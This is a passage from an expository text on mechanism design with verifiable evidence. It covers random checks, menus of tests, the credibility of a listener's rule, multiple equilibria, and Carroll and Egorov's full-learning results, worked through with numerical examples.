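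Random requests do not help the listener under foresight, the condition that every justified speaker has one piece of evidence that is hardest to imitate. The listener can always ask for that piece, and it does no harm if the speaker predicts the request. Foresight is sufficient for this result but not necessary. The employer with the threshold of 2/3 does not need a lottery either, although some people can imitate one of a good applicant's two scores and different people can imitate the other.

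Sher notes that in the problem where the rule divides five facts into the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, every optimal deterministic rule must treat equivalent facts differently. With random requests, at least one optimal rule always treats them alike. Sher suggests that arbitrary categories may be an imperfect substitute for random requests.

Suppose the speaker names three favourable facts and the listener checks two of them at random. A speaker with only two favourable facts has to invent the third, and he goes undetected only if she checks the two real ones, which happens with probability 1/3. Ten of the 32 states have exactly two favourable facts, so the expected number of errors is 10/3, the same total that the L constraints allowed when errors could be fractions. The error probability is about 10.4 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the two groups, and neither side needs to know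 which facts belong together.

### When a weaker test is worth offering

In all these problems, a check reveals the truth. Exams and interviews are less reliable, and some people who deserve to pass will fail. In *Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests*, Hancart (2022) studied a listener who offers the speaker a choice of tests with uncertain results. He asked when she should include a test that is less informative than another on the menu.

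One example concerns a university that lets applicants skip a standardised test. Suppose it has 100 applicants. Fifty-five are strong students who always pass the test, 15 are good students who do badly on tests and pass half the time, and 30 are unqualified but pass two times in three. If everyone takes the test and the university admits those who pass, it will on average turn away 7.5 good students and admit 20 unqualified ones, a total of 27.5 errors.

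Now suppose applicants can skip the test, and the university admits two thirds of those who do. The strong students still take it. The unqualified gain nothing by skipping, because their chance of admission is 2/3 either way. The good students who do badly on tests skip it, and their chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The university now turns away five of them, and its expected errors fall to 25. If it admitted everyone who skipped, all the unqualified applicants would skip too, and it would make 30 errors.

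Accepting applicants at random helps here, although it never did when evidence was certain. In the speaker-shows model, a deterministic rule gives every speaker a 0 or 1 chance of acceptance. A test with uncertain results gives unqualified applicants a chance between 0 and 1, and the university can accept those who skip the test with the same probability without attracting anyone new.

Hancart also worked out when a weaker test is useful, for the case where every test is pass or fail and one is more informative than all the others. The answer depends on how the applicants rank by their chance of passing the most informative test. If the applicants the listener wants are all next to each other in this ranking, she should offer only that test, whatever the proportions of each kind of applicant. If some unwanted applicants rank between two kinds she wants, there are proportions for which including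 a weaker test improves her decisions. If she wants both the best and the worst performers, the optimal menu always includes a weaker test. Unwanted applicants can rank between wanted ones when the most informative test leaves out something that matters, or measures only a rough proxy for it.

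## Whether the listener would keep to the rule

A listener who has announced a rule may regret it after hearing the speaker. Suppose an employer promises to hire anyone who shows a score of at least 2/3, and a worker shows her a 0.7. She can infer something about his other score from his choice to show this one. If that inference made him look undeserving, she would want to break her promise, and workers who foresaw this would not rely on it.

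In this case, the listener wants to follow the rule whatever score she sees. If workers always show their better score, someone who shows more than 2/3 probably deserves the job, and someone who shows less probably doesn't. The workers can't gain by showing their worse score. The rule is therefore credible, meaning that it is the listener's plan in some equilibrium.

Credibility requires only that some way of choosing among the speaker's equally good options leaves the listener content with her rule, and other ways may not. For example, a worker with scores of 0.6 and 0.65 fails whichever one he shows, so he loses nothing by showing the 0.6. But if all workers with two scores below 2/3 showed the lower one, a 0.6 would prove that the other score was at least 0.6 too, and the employer would want to hire whoever showed it, despite her rule.

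### The hawk, the dove and the pretender

Glazer and Rubinstein give an example in which the listener's promise looks harder to keep. A television producer wants a guest with strong views, whatever they are. Of every 100 candidates, 20 are hawks, 20 are doves, 30 are pretenders who can talk like either, and 30 know nothing and can only stay silent. The producer wants to invite only the hawks and doves. She interviews each candidate, who can make a hawkish or dovish statement or say nothing, as far as his type allows.

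A naive producer who hears a dovish statement reasons that it must come from one of the 20 doves or 30 pretenders. The chance that the candidate is a dove is only 40 per cent, so she turns the candidate away. She does the same with hawkish statements, so she invites no one and wrongly rejects all 40 hawks and doves.

She does better if she promises to invite anyone who makes either statement, because she then errs only on the 30 pretenders. The naive producer mistakenly counts every pretender twice, once as a possible dove and once as a possible hawk, although each makes only one statement.

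Whether she would keep this promise depends on how the pretenders divide between the two statements. Both statements get a pretender invited, so he has no reason to prefer one. If all the pretenders talk like doves, a dovish statement comes from 20 doves and 30 pretenders, and she will want to turn the candidate away. If the pretenders split equally, it comes from 20 doves and 15 pretenders, so the chance of a dove is 4/7 and she is happy to invite him.

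Glazer and Rubinstein say that the rule's credibility depends on the knife-edge condition that the pretender mixes equally, but the producer will keep her promise as long as neither statement comes from more than 20 pretenders. Anywhere from 10 to 20 of the 30 can therefore talk like doves. The range narrows as pretenders become more common. With 40, they would have to split equally, and with more than 40, no split would work. In that last case the promise would also no longer be her best rule, because she could limit her errors to 40 by inviting no one.

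### Why every best rule survives

Glazer and Rubinstein proved that in every speaker-shows problem with finitely many states, every optimal rule is credible. Their proof uses the version of the problem in which an official opens bridges to travellers, some welcome and some not, and each traveller goes to the bridge most likely to be open among those he can use.

The official will want to keep to her policy if the crowd at each bridge meets two conditions. At any bridge she sometimes opens, at least as many welcome as unwelcome travellers must be waiting. At any bridge she sometimes closes, there must be at least as many unwelcome travellers as welcome ones. Travellers with several equally good bridges can divide themselves among them in many ways, and the proof must show that at least one division meets both conditions.

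Suppose that in the closest division, unwelcome travellers still outnumber welcome ones at some open bridge. If some of the unwelcome travellers could cross just as easily at a bridge with welcome travellers to spare, moving them there would reduce the imbalance. So would a chain of moves, with some travellers going from the first bridge to a second and others from the second to a third. The closest division leaves no such moves, so the unwelcome travellers at the overloaded bridge, and at any bridges linked to it in this way, have no equally good bridge elsewhere. If the official opened these bridges slightly less often, she would therefore hold back more unwelcome travellers than welcome ones. That would improve her policy, which is impossible if it was already the best. A similar argument covers a bridge that she sometimes closes to a mostly welcome crowd.

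In the television example, the two statements are the bridges. If all 30 pretenders choose the dovish one, between 10 and 20 of them have to move to the other so that neither bridge is overloaded. With more than 40 pretenders, at least one bridge is overloaded however they divide, and the producer does better by closing both.

Results like this are rare. In most problems where one party can commit to a rule before the other moves, the first party would later prefer to break it. Glazer and Rubinstein knew of no general principle that explained why their listener would not, and they left the question open.

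### Lies that support a random check

In the listener-checks model, the listener can break her promise in more ways. She could check an aspect other than the one the lottery picks, or skip the check. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that a best rule using at most a fair coin is credible here too, and worked out how the speaker has to lie for the rule to be credible.

The lies come from the Ls, the groups of one justified and two unjustified states in which every rule's errors add up to at least 1. When Ls are disjoint, counting them gives a lower bound on the error. When they overlap, we can give each L a weight λ instead, so that the weights of all the Ls containing a state x add up to no more than its probability p(x). For any rule, we then have

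Σ p(x) · μ(x) ≥ Σ λ(L) · (sum of the errors in L) ≥ Σ λ(L).

So the total weight is a lower bound on the error probability. Finding the weights that maximise this bound is another linear programme, called the *dual* of the one that finds the best rule. The two programmes have the same value by a standard theorem, so the best bound equals the lowest possible error.

The weights also describe a strategy for the speaker. If his request is justified, he tells the truth. If it is unjustified and the true state is x, then for each L that contains x, he claims to be in L's justified state with probability λ(L)/p(x). With any remaining probability, he admits that the request is unjustified.

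In the example of the judge who wants to release a suspect if two witnesses' testimonies differ, each testimony takes the value 1, 2 or 3. There are six Ls, one for each state in which the testimonies differ, and we can give each L a weight of 1/36. The weights add up to 1/6, the error probability of the coin toss. When both testimonies are 1, the lawyer chooses at random among four lies: "1 and 2", "1 and 3", "2 and 1" and "3 and 1".

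Now suppose the judge hears "1 and 2". The claim is true with probability 2/3. With probability 1/6 both testimonies are 1, and with probability 1/6 both are 2. Her options are:

| What the judge does | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Holds the suspect | 2/3 |
| Releases him without a check | 1/3 |
| Checks the first witness and releases him if the claim holds up | 1/6 |
| Checks the second witness and releases him if the claim holds up | 1/6 |

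She wants to check a witness and doesn't mind which, so she is willing to toss the coin. The coin makes the lawyer's four lies equally good. If she always checked the first witness, she would do just as well against these lies, but the lawyer would start lying only about the second. Glazer and Rubinstein's solution gives a weight of 1/18 to only three of the six Ls. The lawyer then tells different lies, but she is still willing to toss the same coin.

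The construction also works when the best rule is to reject everyone. If the judge wants the testimonies to agree, the nine states form three disjoint Ls, each with a weight of 1/9. The claim "both are 1" then comes equally often from lawyers whose true states are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The judge errs a third of the time whether she holds the suspect without checking or investigates either witness and releases the suspect if that witness's testimony matches the claim, so she has no reason to start checking.

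Glazer and Rubinstein admit that sequential equilibrium is a rather weak test in this model. It does not restrict what the listener believes after a message that no speaker was supposed to send, so she can always justify a rejection by assuming that the speaker's case is one she should reject.

### A good equilibrium among many

These theorems show that the best rule is the listener's plan in at least one equilibrium. But the two sides may end up in a different equilibrium, which can be much worse.

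In the television example, suppose every candidate stays silent. Only 40 of the 100 candidates are hawks or doves, so the producer invites no one. If someone spoke, she could suppose that he was a pretender and turn him away too. The candidates then have no reason to speak, and she makes the same 40 errors as the naive producer.

The judge can get stuck in a similar way. If the lawyer says the same thing whatever the testimonies are, she learns nothing from him. Checking one witness doesn't help her either, so she releases everyone and errs a third of the time, twice as often as with the coin. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium. The lawyer can't change this by saying something informative, because the judge ignores whatever he says.

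Bad equilibria can also involve informative evidence. In the five-facts problem with two facts shown, accepting every pair of favourable facts leads to ten errors in 32 states, while the best rule leads to four. The ten speakers with exactly three favourable facts can each show a different pair. Every pair then comes from at least one justified speaker and exactly one unjustified speaker, so the listener is willing to accept them all. Accepting every favourable pair is therefore as credible as the best rule.

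A listener who can commit chooses the equilibrium by announcing her rule. Without commitment, she and the speaker need another way to reach the same expectations, such as a convention.

### When the speaker can show everything

In a 2017 paper, Hart and colleagues found conditions under which a listener who cannot commit to a rule is sure to do as well as one who can. In their model, the speaker can show all his evidence or hold some of it back, and the listener chooses a reward on a scale instead of only accepting or rejecting.

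In one of their examples, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Without commitment, those with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so professors who show nothing are worth 50 on average, and the dean pays them 50.

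The dean would like to separate the professors with bad evidence from those with none, but only so that she can pay them less, since they are worth less. If she could commit, she could get them to reveal bad evidence by paying more for it than for no evidence. That would defeat the purpose of separating them, so commitment gains her nothing. The same reasoning helps explain the result for two actions, because a listener could persuade an unjustified speaker to reveal that he is unjustified only by giving him at least as good a chance of acceptance as he would have had anyway.

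Hart and colleagues rule out bad equilibria by giving the whole truth a slight advantage. They assume that a professor shows everything if hiding some of it would bring the same salary, and that there is a tiny chance that any professor shows everything regardless. They call the resulting equilibria *truth-leaning*. Suppose some professors with a good letter also have a bad one that they could hide. Then in one equilibrium no one shows anything and everyone gets 60, because the dean would take a good letter as a sign that its owner was hiding a bad one. Truth-leaning eliminates this equilibrium because a professor who shows only a good letter by chance has nothing to hide. The dean therefore has to pay what such a professor is worth, and everyone with a good letter will want to show it.

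Hart and colleagues proved that every truth-leaning equilibrium in their model has the same outcome as the best rule with commitment. Besides assumptions about the structure of the evidence, the proof requires that every speaker prefer higher rewards and that the listener's expected payoff have a single peak, whatever she believes about the speaker.

They apply the result to a defendant's right to silence. A court that draws unfavourable inferences from silence is playing an equilibrium, and no rule it could commit to does better, so they conclude that the law shouldn't forbid such inferences. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, including that an innocent person stays silent only for lack of evidence.

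A limit of one fact breaks the theorem, because a speaker who has two documents and can show only one can't tell the whole truth. Take another of their examples, with the salaries multiplied by ten. Three kinds of professor are equally common. The first is worth 0 and has document A, the second is worth 10 and has document B, and the third is worth 30 and has both, but he can show only one. There are three equilibria:

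| What the professor worth 30 shows | Salary for document A | Salary for document B | Dean's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 20 | 67 |
| A | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| A four times in five, otherwise B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 156 |

The dean would commit to the salaries in the first row if she could. They form an equilibrium, but so do the salaries in the other rows, and truth-leaning can't eliminate those equilibria because the professor worth 30 can't reveal everything. Hart and colleagues make the same point about Glazer and Rubinstein's setting, where some equilibrium always matches the best rule but not every equilibrium does.

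Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extended the result to several speakers competing for the listener's favour. Suppose a dean has a post to give to one of several departments, each of which may have evidence of how much the post would achieve there. The dean can do as well without commitment or lotteries as with them. Each department does best by making the dean's estimate of the post's value there as high as possible, whatever the others show.

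The best rule is simple if each department can either prove its exact value or prove nothing. For each department, the dean works out the value she would expect if it showed no evidence, allowing for the chance that it was hiding something. The department with the highest expected value is the favourite. It gets the post unless another department proves a value above that figure, in which case the post goes to the department with the highest proven value.

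Ben-Porath and colleagues also assume normality, which means that neither time nor anything else limits how much evidence a speaker can present. This condition fails when an employer has time for only one reference. The relevant theorems for a listener who can see only one fact are therefore Glazer and Rubinstein's, which leave the problem of several equilibria unsolved.

### When a promise is worth something

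With three actions, the listener may want to break her best rule. Glazer and Rubinstein show this with the problem on which the example of the senior and junior posts is based. In the example, everyone has a diploma, but only the 60 per cent of applicants suited to the junior post have a trade certificate. The employer gains 1 from a good match and loses 1 from a bad one. Her best deterministic rule, which gives the junior post to certificate holders and turns everyone else away, earns her 0.6.

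If applicants believe her, everyone who has a certificate shows it. An applicant who shows a diploma must then be suited to the senior post, and she will want to give it to him. But if applicants expect this, those with certificates will show their diplomas instead.

Without commitment, she gets only 0.2 in any equilibrium. Let r be the share of certificate holders who show diplomas instead. If r is below 2/3, most people who show diplomas are suited to the senior post, so she gives it to all of them. But then no one shows a certificate, so r would be 1, a contradiction. If r is at least 2/3, she gains 0.6(1 − r) from those who show certificates. She does best to give everyone else the junior post, which yields 0.6r − 0.4. The total is 0.2 whatever r is. A promise to turn away everyone with only a diploma therefore raises her payoff by 0.4, because it lets her threaten to reject people she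 would like to hire.

Sher showed that this kind of threat has no value if the listener's payoff is a concave function of the speaker's, the same condition under which she gains nothing from lotteries. The employer with two posts doesn't meet this condition, but the dean who can see only one document does, because her loss is the square of the difference between salary and value. Her best salaries therefore form an equilibrium even though the professor can't show everything.

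Commitment can also help when speakers want different things. In another example from Hart and colleagues, a professor with no evidence is worth 60 and wants as high a salary as possible. A professor with bad evidence is worth 30 and wants a salary close to 50, perhaps because a higher one would bring duties he dislikes. The two are equally common. Without commitment, the dean pays both of them 45 and is off by 15 each time. Suppose she instead promises 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none. Both salaries are equally far from 50, so the professor with bad evidence is willing to reveal it. She then pays him what he is worth and is off by only 10 for the professor with no evidence. But the promise is hard to keep, because once a professor shows nothing, she knows he is worth 60 and would like to pay him that.

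### When the speaker is the one who might commit

In other problems, the speaker would benefit from binding himself. *Communicating with Anecdotes* studies a speaker who has many noisy readings of the truth and can show only one. Unlike the speaker who just wants a yes, he wants the listener's action to follow the truth, but shifted in the direction he prefers. For example, a politician might want an investor to respond to the real state of the economy, but a little more optimistically than the investor would like.

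A speaker who has many readings and can't commit shows one of the most extreme. The listener expects this and corrects for it, so on average he doesn't move her action in his direction. But extreme readings usually say less about the truth than typical ones do, so her action becomes less accurate, which leaves them both worse off. If he could commit, he would show the most representative reading instead, however much their preferences differed. Without commitment, if very extreme readings are common enough, the listener may prefer a like-minded speaker with only a few readings to an expert with different aims.

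A speaker who cares only about acceptance may also want to commit, as in the example of a prosecutor with a fixed policy on evidence. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* examines when he can do as well without commitment, if he can make any true statement about the state, however vague. Suppose there are ten equally likely states, the request is justified in three of them, and the listener accepts when it is at least as likely to be justified as not. The speaker can then say "the state is one of these six", naming those three and three particular others. A speaker in one of the remaining four states can't say this, because it would be false. The listener accepts because the request is justified in half of the six, so the speaker succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the most he could achieve with commitment.

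Suppose the state is justified with probability 0.3 and unjustified with probability 0.7. With commitment, the speaker could still succeed 60 per cent of the time by imitating the justified speaker in three out of every seven unjustified cases. Without commitment, he would imitate the justified speaker in every unjustified case, and the listener would stop believing him. Only justified speakers, who can prove their state, would succeed. The paper shows that, in general, the speaker doesn't need commitment if and only if one of his best policies never randomises and, in every state, gives him at least what he would get by revealing that state. When the listener has two actions, some best policy always meets the second condition, so the speaker needs commitment only if every best policy that meets it randomises.

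### What talk is worth to a seller

Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the listener's best rule and then asked whether she would keep to it. Ball and Gao assume from the start that the listener cannot commit to a rule, and ask what the speaker can gain by talking. In the equilibria they study, a seller names the k best attributes of a product. The buyer can check only one attribute, picks it at random from those k, and buys at a fixed price if it is good.

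Suppose a product has two attributes, each independently good with probability 1/2. Its value to the buyer is the number of good attributes, and the price is 0.8. If the seller says nothing, the buyer checks either attribute. A good one raises the expected value to 1.5, so she buys, and a bad one lowers it to 0.5, so she doesn't. She buys half the time, so her expected payoff is 1/2 × (1.5 − 0.8) = 0.35.

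If the seller names the better attribute and she checks that one, she buys whenever at least one attribute is good, which happens three quarters of the time. She never passes up a product with a good attribute, so the expected value of what she buys is 1, and her payoff is 1 − 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.40. She could do no better if she knew both attributes, because at a price of 0.8 a single good one makes the product worth buying. The seller's expected revenue rises from 0.40 to 0.60.

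This arrangement fails at a price of 1.2. The buyer now wants the product only if both attributes are good. If the seller names the better one, she learns more by checking the other, because both are good if the worse one is. Her payoff would be 1/4 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.20, compared with 0.10 from checking the one he named. But a seller who expected her to check the other attribute would name the worse one. She can't do better than the 0.15 she gets by ignoring him. The weighted errors in the L formed by the three states with at least one good attribute imply that she couldn't do better with commitment either.

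In general, an equilibrium in which the seller names k attributes exists if and only if the price lies between two limits:

- The lower limit is the product's expected value when the buyer checks a named attribute and finds that it is bad. At any lower price, she would buy anyway.
- The upper limit is its expected value when a randomly chosen named attribute is good and a randomly chosen unnamed one is bad. At any higher price, she would rather check an unnamed attribute.

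The upper limit has this form because an unnamed attribute can be good only if all the named ones are. If the buyer checked an unnamed attribute instead, her decision would therefore change only when the named attribute she would have checked is good and the unnamed one is bad. She is willing to check a named attribute as long as she wants to buy in those cases. With two independent attributes, the limits for k = 1 are 0 and 1.

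Ball and Gao also give an example with four attributes, in which the number of good ones is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the value is again that number. Working out their limits gives:

| Attributes the seller names | Prices at which this is an equilibrium | Chance of a sale | Revenue at the highest such price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.67 | 80% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 2 | 70% | 1.40 |
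| 3 | 0.67 to 2.33 | 60% | 1.40 |
| None, and the buyer's decision depends on a random check | 1 to 3 | 50% | 1.50 |

As the seller names more attributes, the buyer is less likely to find a good one, but a good result tells her more, so she will pay a higher price. The price ranges for different numbers of attributes overlap, so several equilibria again exist at once. At a price of 1.5, for example, the seller could name one, two or three attributes, or say nothing.

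Ball and Gao proved that with any number of attributes, the seller can gain by talking only if the price is within a certain range. The price must be high enough that a buyer who checks at random and finds a bad attribute won't buy, but no higher than the upper limit for naming all attributes but one. In the example with four attributes, he can gain at prices above 1 and up to 2.33. Below that range, the buyer would buy without his help, and above it, she can't trust any advice about what to check.

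At any price in this range, the seller does best among these equilibria by naming as few attributes as the price allows. No other equilibrium of any kind is better for both him and the buyer. At the upper limit for each k, no other equilibrium is better for the seller, and the buyer gets only what she would get by checking an attribute at random.

If the seller can also set the price before he learns the attributes, he does best at one of these upper limits, at the highest price at which the buyer always buys without advice, or at the highest price at which she buys after a good random check. In the example with four attributes, he charges 3 and says nothing useful. With two independent attributes, he earns 0.75 either by charging 1 and naming the better attribute or by charging 1.5 and leaving the buyer to check at random. The lower price gives the buyer an expected payoff of 0.25 instead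 of 0.

Similar equilibria exist when the buyer can check several attributes but not all of them. She checks as many of the named ones as she can and buys if enough of them are good. Each number k of named attributes again has its own range of prices, and the ranges move up as k increases.

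## When one check reveals the whole report

In the problems so far, the listener chose between a few responses to a claim. Suppose instead that she wants to know every aspect of the speaker's state but can still check only one. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, showed that in many cases she can achieve *full learning*, meaning that she ends up certain of the whole state whichever aspect she checks.

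Their main example is a programmer applying for a job. His skill level is x in maths and y in coding. He knows both levels, but the employer doesn't. She has time to give him only one test, which measures one of the two skills exactly. He wants her to think that x + y is as high as possible, perhaps because his salary will depend on her estimate.

If she picks the test without asking him anything, she learns one skill and nothing about the other. If she lets him pick, he takes the test in his better skill, so when he scores 0.6 in maths, all she learns about his coding skill is that it is at most 0.6.

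In Carroll and Egorov's solution, he chooses the probability that she gives him the maths test. Otherwise she gives him the coding test. She assumes that he has chosen x/(x + y), the share of maths in his total skill.

A candidate with x = 0.6 and y = 0.3 should therefore name 2/3, which lets the employer work out both skills from either test. If he gets the maths test, he scores 0.6. She takes this to be two thirds of his total, so she infers a total of 0.9 and a coding skill of 0.3. If he gets the coding test, he scores 0.3, which she takes to be one third of his total. She again infers a total of 0.9, and a maths skill of 0.6.

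He might ask for even odds instead, hoping to look as good at coding as at maths. This works if he gets the maths test and backfires if he gets the coding test:

| Probability of the maths test that he names | Total she infers from the maths test | Total she infers from the coding test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2/3 (the truth) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3/4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
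| 1 | 0.6 | never given | 0.6 |

If he names any probability q strictly between 0 and 1, she infers a total of x/q from the maths test and y/(1 − q) from the coding test. On average she infers

q · x/q + (1 − q) · y/(1 − q) = x + y.

If he names a lower q, his maths score counts for more, but his chance of taking the maths test falls by the same factor.

No answer therefore gives him a higher average payoff than the truth, but most other answers give him the same average. If he dislikes risk even slightly, he will prefer the truth to those answers, because it gives him 0.9 for certain and they give him a gamble. Carroll and Egorov prove more generally that a rule that achieves full learning still does so if we replace the speaker's payoff with any increasing, concave function of it.

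The employer doesn't need to know how common each skill level is. She also doesn't need to commit to the lottery, because she expects to learn the same thing from either test and is willing to give whichever one comes up. Even a candidate who overrates both his skills by ten per cent will name the right share.

### What one check has to deter

In the general model, a state a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists the values of n aspects, each 0 or higher. V(a) is the speaker's payoff when the listener is certain that the state is a. V never falls when an aspect rises, and it is 0 in the worst state, where every aspect is 0. The listener chooses what to check but has no control over V. For example, an interviewer may have to report honestly to a supervisor who sets the salary.

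Suppose the speaker claims a complete state c, and the listener then checks aspect i with probability pᵢ(c). If the check contradicts the claim, she assumes the worst state, and he gets 0. Carroll and Egorov show that if any scheme achieves full learning, a scheme of this form does too. It works if, for every true state a and every claim c,

V(a) ≥ V(c) · Σ pᵢ(c), summed over the aspects i on which a and c agree.

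The left side is the speaker's payoff from telling the truth. The right side is his expected payoff from claiming c, since he gets V(c) only if the listener checks an aspect he was honest about.

The condition is easy to meet when the payoff is additive, so that V(a) = v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ), with each vᵢ(0) = 0. The listener checks each aspect in proportion to its contribution:

pᵢ(a) = vᵢ(aᵢ)/V(a).

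A liar's expected payoff is then the sum of the contributions of the aspects he reported honestly, and telling the truth would have earned him at least as much. This holds for any number of aspects. For example, a candidate with skills of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 takes one of three tests, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent respectively, and the employer learns all three skills. By contrast, if the listener can only accept or reject, one check guarantees him very little gain when there are many aspects.

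No other probabilities would work. A candidate with nothing in maths and 0.3 in coding could also claim 0.6 in maths and 0.3 in coding, and he would get 0.9 unless the employer tested his maths. He would get 0.3 by being honest, so she has to test maths at least two thirds of the time to deter him. She also has to test coding at least a third of the time to deter a candidate with 0.6 in maths and nothing in coding. These minimums add up to 1, so neither probability can be higher. The same argument fixes every pᵢ in the additive case, for any number of aspects.

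### Substitutes and complements

With other payoffs, the minimum probabilities may add up to less than 1, which leaves the listener some freedom, or to more than 1, which makes full learning impossible. For two aspects, the speakers she most needs to deter from claiming (a₁, a₂) are again those whose true states are (a₁, 0) and (0, a₂). They have the least to lose among those who can pass one of the checks. To deter them, she needs

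p₁ · V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) and p₂ · V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(0, a₂).

Since p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, adding the two conditions gives

V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂).

Carroll and Egorov proved that full learning is possible with two aspects exactly when, in every state, having both skills is worth no more than the sum of what each would be worth alone.

This is always true of *substitutes*, where improving one skill adds less to the payoff the better the other skill is. An extreme case is a job in which only the better skill counts, so V(a₁, a₂) = max(a₁, a₂). The employer can ask the candidate for both skills and always test the one he says is higher. A candidate with 0.6 in maths and 0.3 in coding gains nothing by exaggerating his maths, because the test would expose him. The test wouldn't catch him if he claimed 0.5 in coding, but that claim wouldn't raise his payoff. The employer learns both skills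 only if he tells the truth about the weaker one, even though he has no reason to care what she believes about it.

Skills are *complements* if improving one adds more value when the other is higher. Let V(a₁, a₂) = min(a₁, a₂), as in a job where the weaker skill limits what the candidate can do. A candidate with skills of 1 and 0 has a value of 0, so he gains from any chance of passing as someone with 1 and 1. To deter him, the employer would have to test the second skill whenever a candidate claims 1 and 1. She would also have to test the first skill every time to deter a candidate with 0 and 1, but she can test only one. She has the same problem if the payoff is the product of the two skills.

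With more than two aspects, comparing the whole with its separate parts isn't enough. Suppose a candidate earns 1 if one or two of his three skills are good, and 2 if all three are. Together, the three skills are worth less than the sum of their separate values, 3. But a candidate with exactly two good skills can claim three, and the employer deters him only if she tests the missing skill at least half the time. Any of the three could be missing, so the probabilities would have to add up to at least 1.5, which is impossible when she can test only one skill.

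The general condition covers every such group. Let a_S be the state that keeps the aspects in group S and sets the others to 0. Give each group a weight λ_S of at least 0, so that for each aspect, the weights of the groups that contain it add up to 1. Full learning is possible if and only if, for every state a and all such weights,

V(a) ≤ Σ λ_S · V(a_S), summed over all groups S.

In the example, a weight of 1/2 on each pair of skills gives 2 ≤ 1.5, which is false. The condition is necessary because a speaker in state a_S can claim that the state is a and get V(a) whenever the listener checks an aspect in S. Multiplying each group's constraint by its weight and adding the results gives the inequality.

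When the condition holds, the listener can divide V(a) into shares, one for each aspect, so that the shares of any group S of aspects add up to no more than V(a_S). This is like splitting a restaurant bill so that no group of diners pays more than it would have at its own table. She then checks each aspect with a probability proportional to its share.

### Why a yes-or-no decision is harder

If the employer never errs, a speaker who only wants acceptance has a payoff of 1 in the justified states and 0 in the others. When she wants at least one good record out of two, the condition for the state with two good records is 1 ≤ 1 + 1, which is true. When she wants both records to be good, the condition is 1 ≤ 0 + 0, which is false. The three states in this inequality form an L, so she can't avoid errors.

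More generally, if better facts never hurt a request, the listener can learn fully only if every justified state has one aspect that would justify the request even if all the others were as bad as possible. She then needs only a list of such facts, not a lottery. Carroll and Egorov's condition therefore identifies the accept-or-reject problems of this kind that are already easy. Ball and Gao say that their model of a buyer who can check one attribute doesn't satisfy the condition. In the earlier example with two attributes, the condition fails at a price of 1.2, where the buyer wants both to be good, but holds at a price of 0.8, where one good attribute is enough.

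Suppose the employer lets the programmer name the odds of taking each test, works out his total skill, and hires him only if it is at least 1. If the candidate with 0.6 and 0.3 tells the truth, she infers 0.9 and rejects him. If he names 0.6 as his probability of taking the maths test, she infers a total of 0.6/0.6 = 1 whenever he takes it, so he gets the job 60 per cent of the time. The risk of lying deterred him when his salary rose steadily with his total, but it is now worth taking because he would be rejected anyway if he told the truth.

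She could make him honest again by promising to hire him with a probability equal to half his total skill. His payoff would again be additive, and she would learn both skills exactly. But she would have to hire many weak candidates and reject many strong ones. If each skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she would err a third of the time. If she simply hired anyone who shows a score of at least 2/3, she would err only a sixth of the time, although she would learn much less about the candidates.

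### How a detected lie is punished

The general condition assumes that the speaker gets nothing after a detected lie. Taken literally, this is an odd belief for the listener to hold. If a candidate claims 0.6 in maths and the test shows 0.5, the employer has proof that he has some skill, yet she treats him as if he had none. Carroll and Egorov offer more natural readings. An employer may refuse to hire anyone she catches lying, and an insurer may not have to honour any part of a claim if one part is false. Or the check may show only whether an aspect has the value claimed, without revealing its true value.

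They also study *trusted verification*, where the listener always believes the result of the check. She can still assume the worst about everything she hasn't checked, but the speaker keeps the credit for what she has. This makes lying less risky. Carroll and Egorov (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, give an example in which the difference matters. In terms of salaries, it looks like this:

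| | No coding | Some coding | Strong coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maths | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Some maths | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Strong maths | 8 | 9 | 12 |

If the employer can pay a liar nothing, she can test each skill half the time when a candidate claims to be strong in both. A candidate with some maths and strong coding earns 9 by telling the truth. If he claims to be strong in both, he gets 12 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 6.

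Under trusted verification, the same candidate gets 7 if the maths test exposes him, because the employer now knows he has some maths. Lying then brings him (12 + 7)/2 = 9.5 on average, more than honesty does. To deter him, she would have to test maths at least 60 per cent of the time. To deter the candidate with the opposite strengths, she would have to test coding at least 60 per cent of the time too. She cannot do both, so full learning is impossible.

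For two aspects, Carroll and Egorov worked out exactly when full learning survives trusted verification. For every state a and every state x that is lower in both aspects, it must be true that

[V(a) − V(x₁, a₂)] · [V(a) − V(a₁, x₂)] ≤ [V(x₁, a₂) − V(x₁, 0)] · [V(a₁, x₂) − V(0, x₂)].

The brackets on the left are the gains from exaggerating one aspect, and those on the right are the losses from being exposed. With the salaries above, the left side is 3 × 3 = 9 and the right side is 2 × 2 = 4.

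Substitutes always allow full learning even under trusted verification, but the listener may have to choose her probabilities more carefully. Suppose only the better skill counts and a candidate claims 1 in maths and 2 in coding. With harsh punishment, the listener can test both skills equally often. Under trusted verification, that rule would lead a candidate with 1 in each to make the same claim, since he would get 2 if she tested maths and still get 1 if she tested coding. She can prevent this by always testing the higher claim. Carroll and Egorov proved that suitable probabilities exist for any number of substitutes, but their proof doesn't give a general formula for them.

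### Small errors and noisy tests

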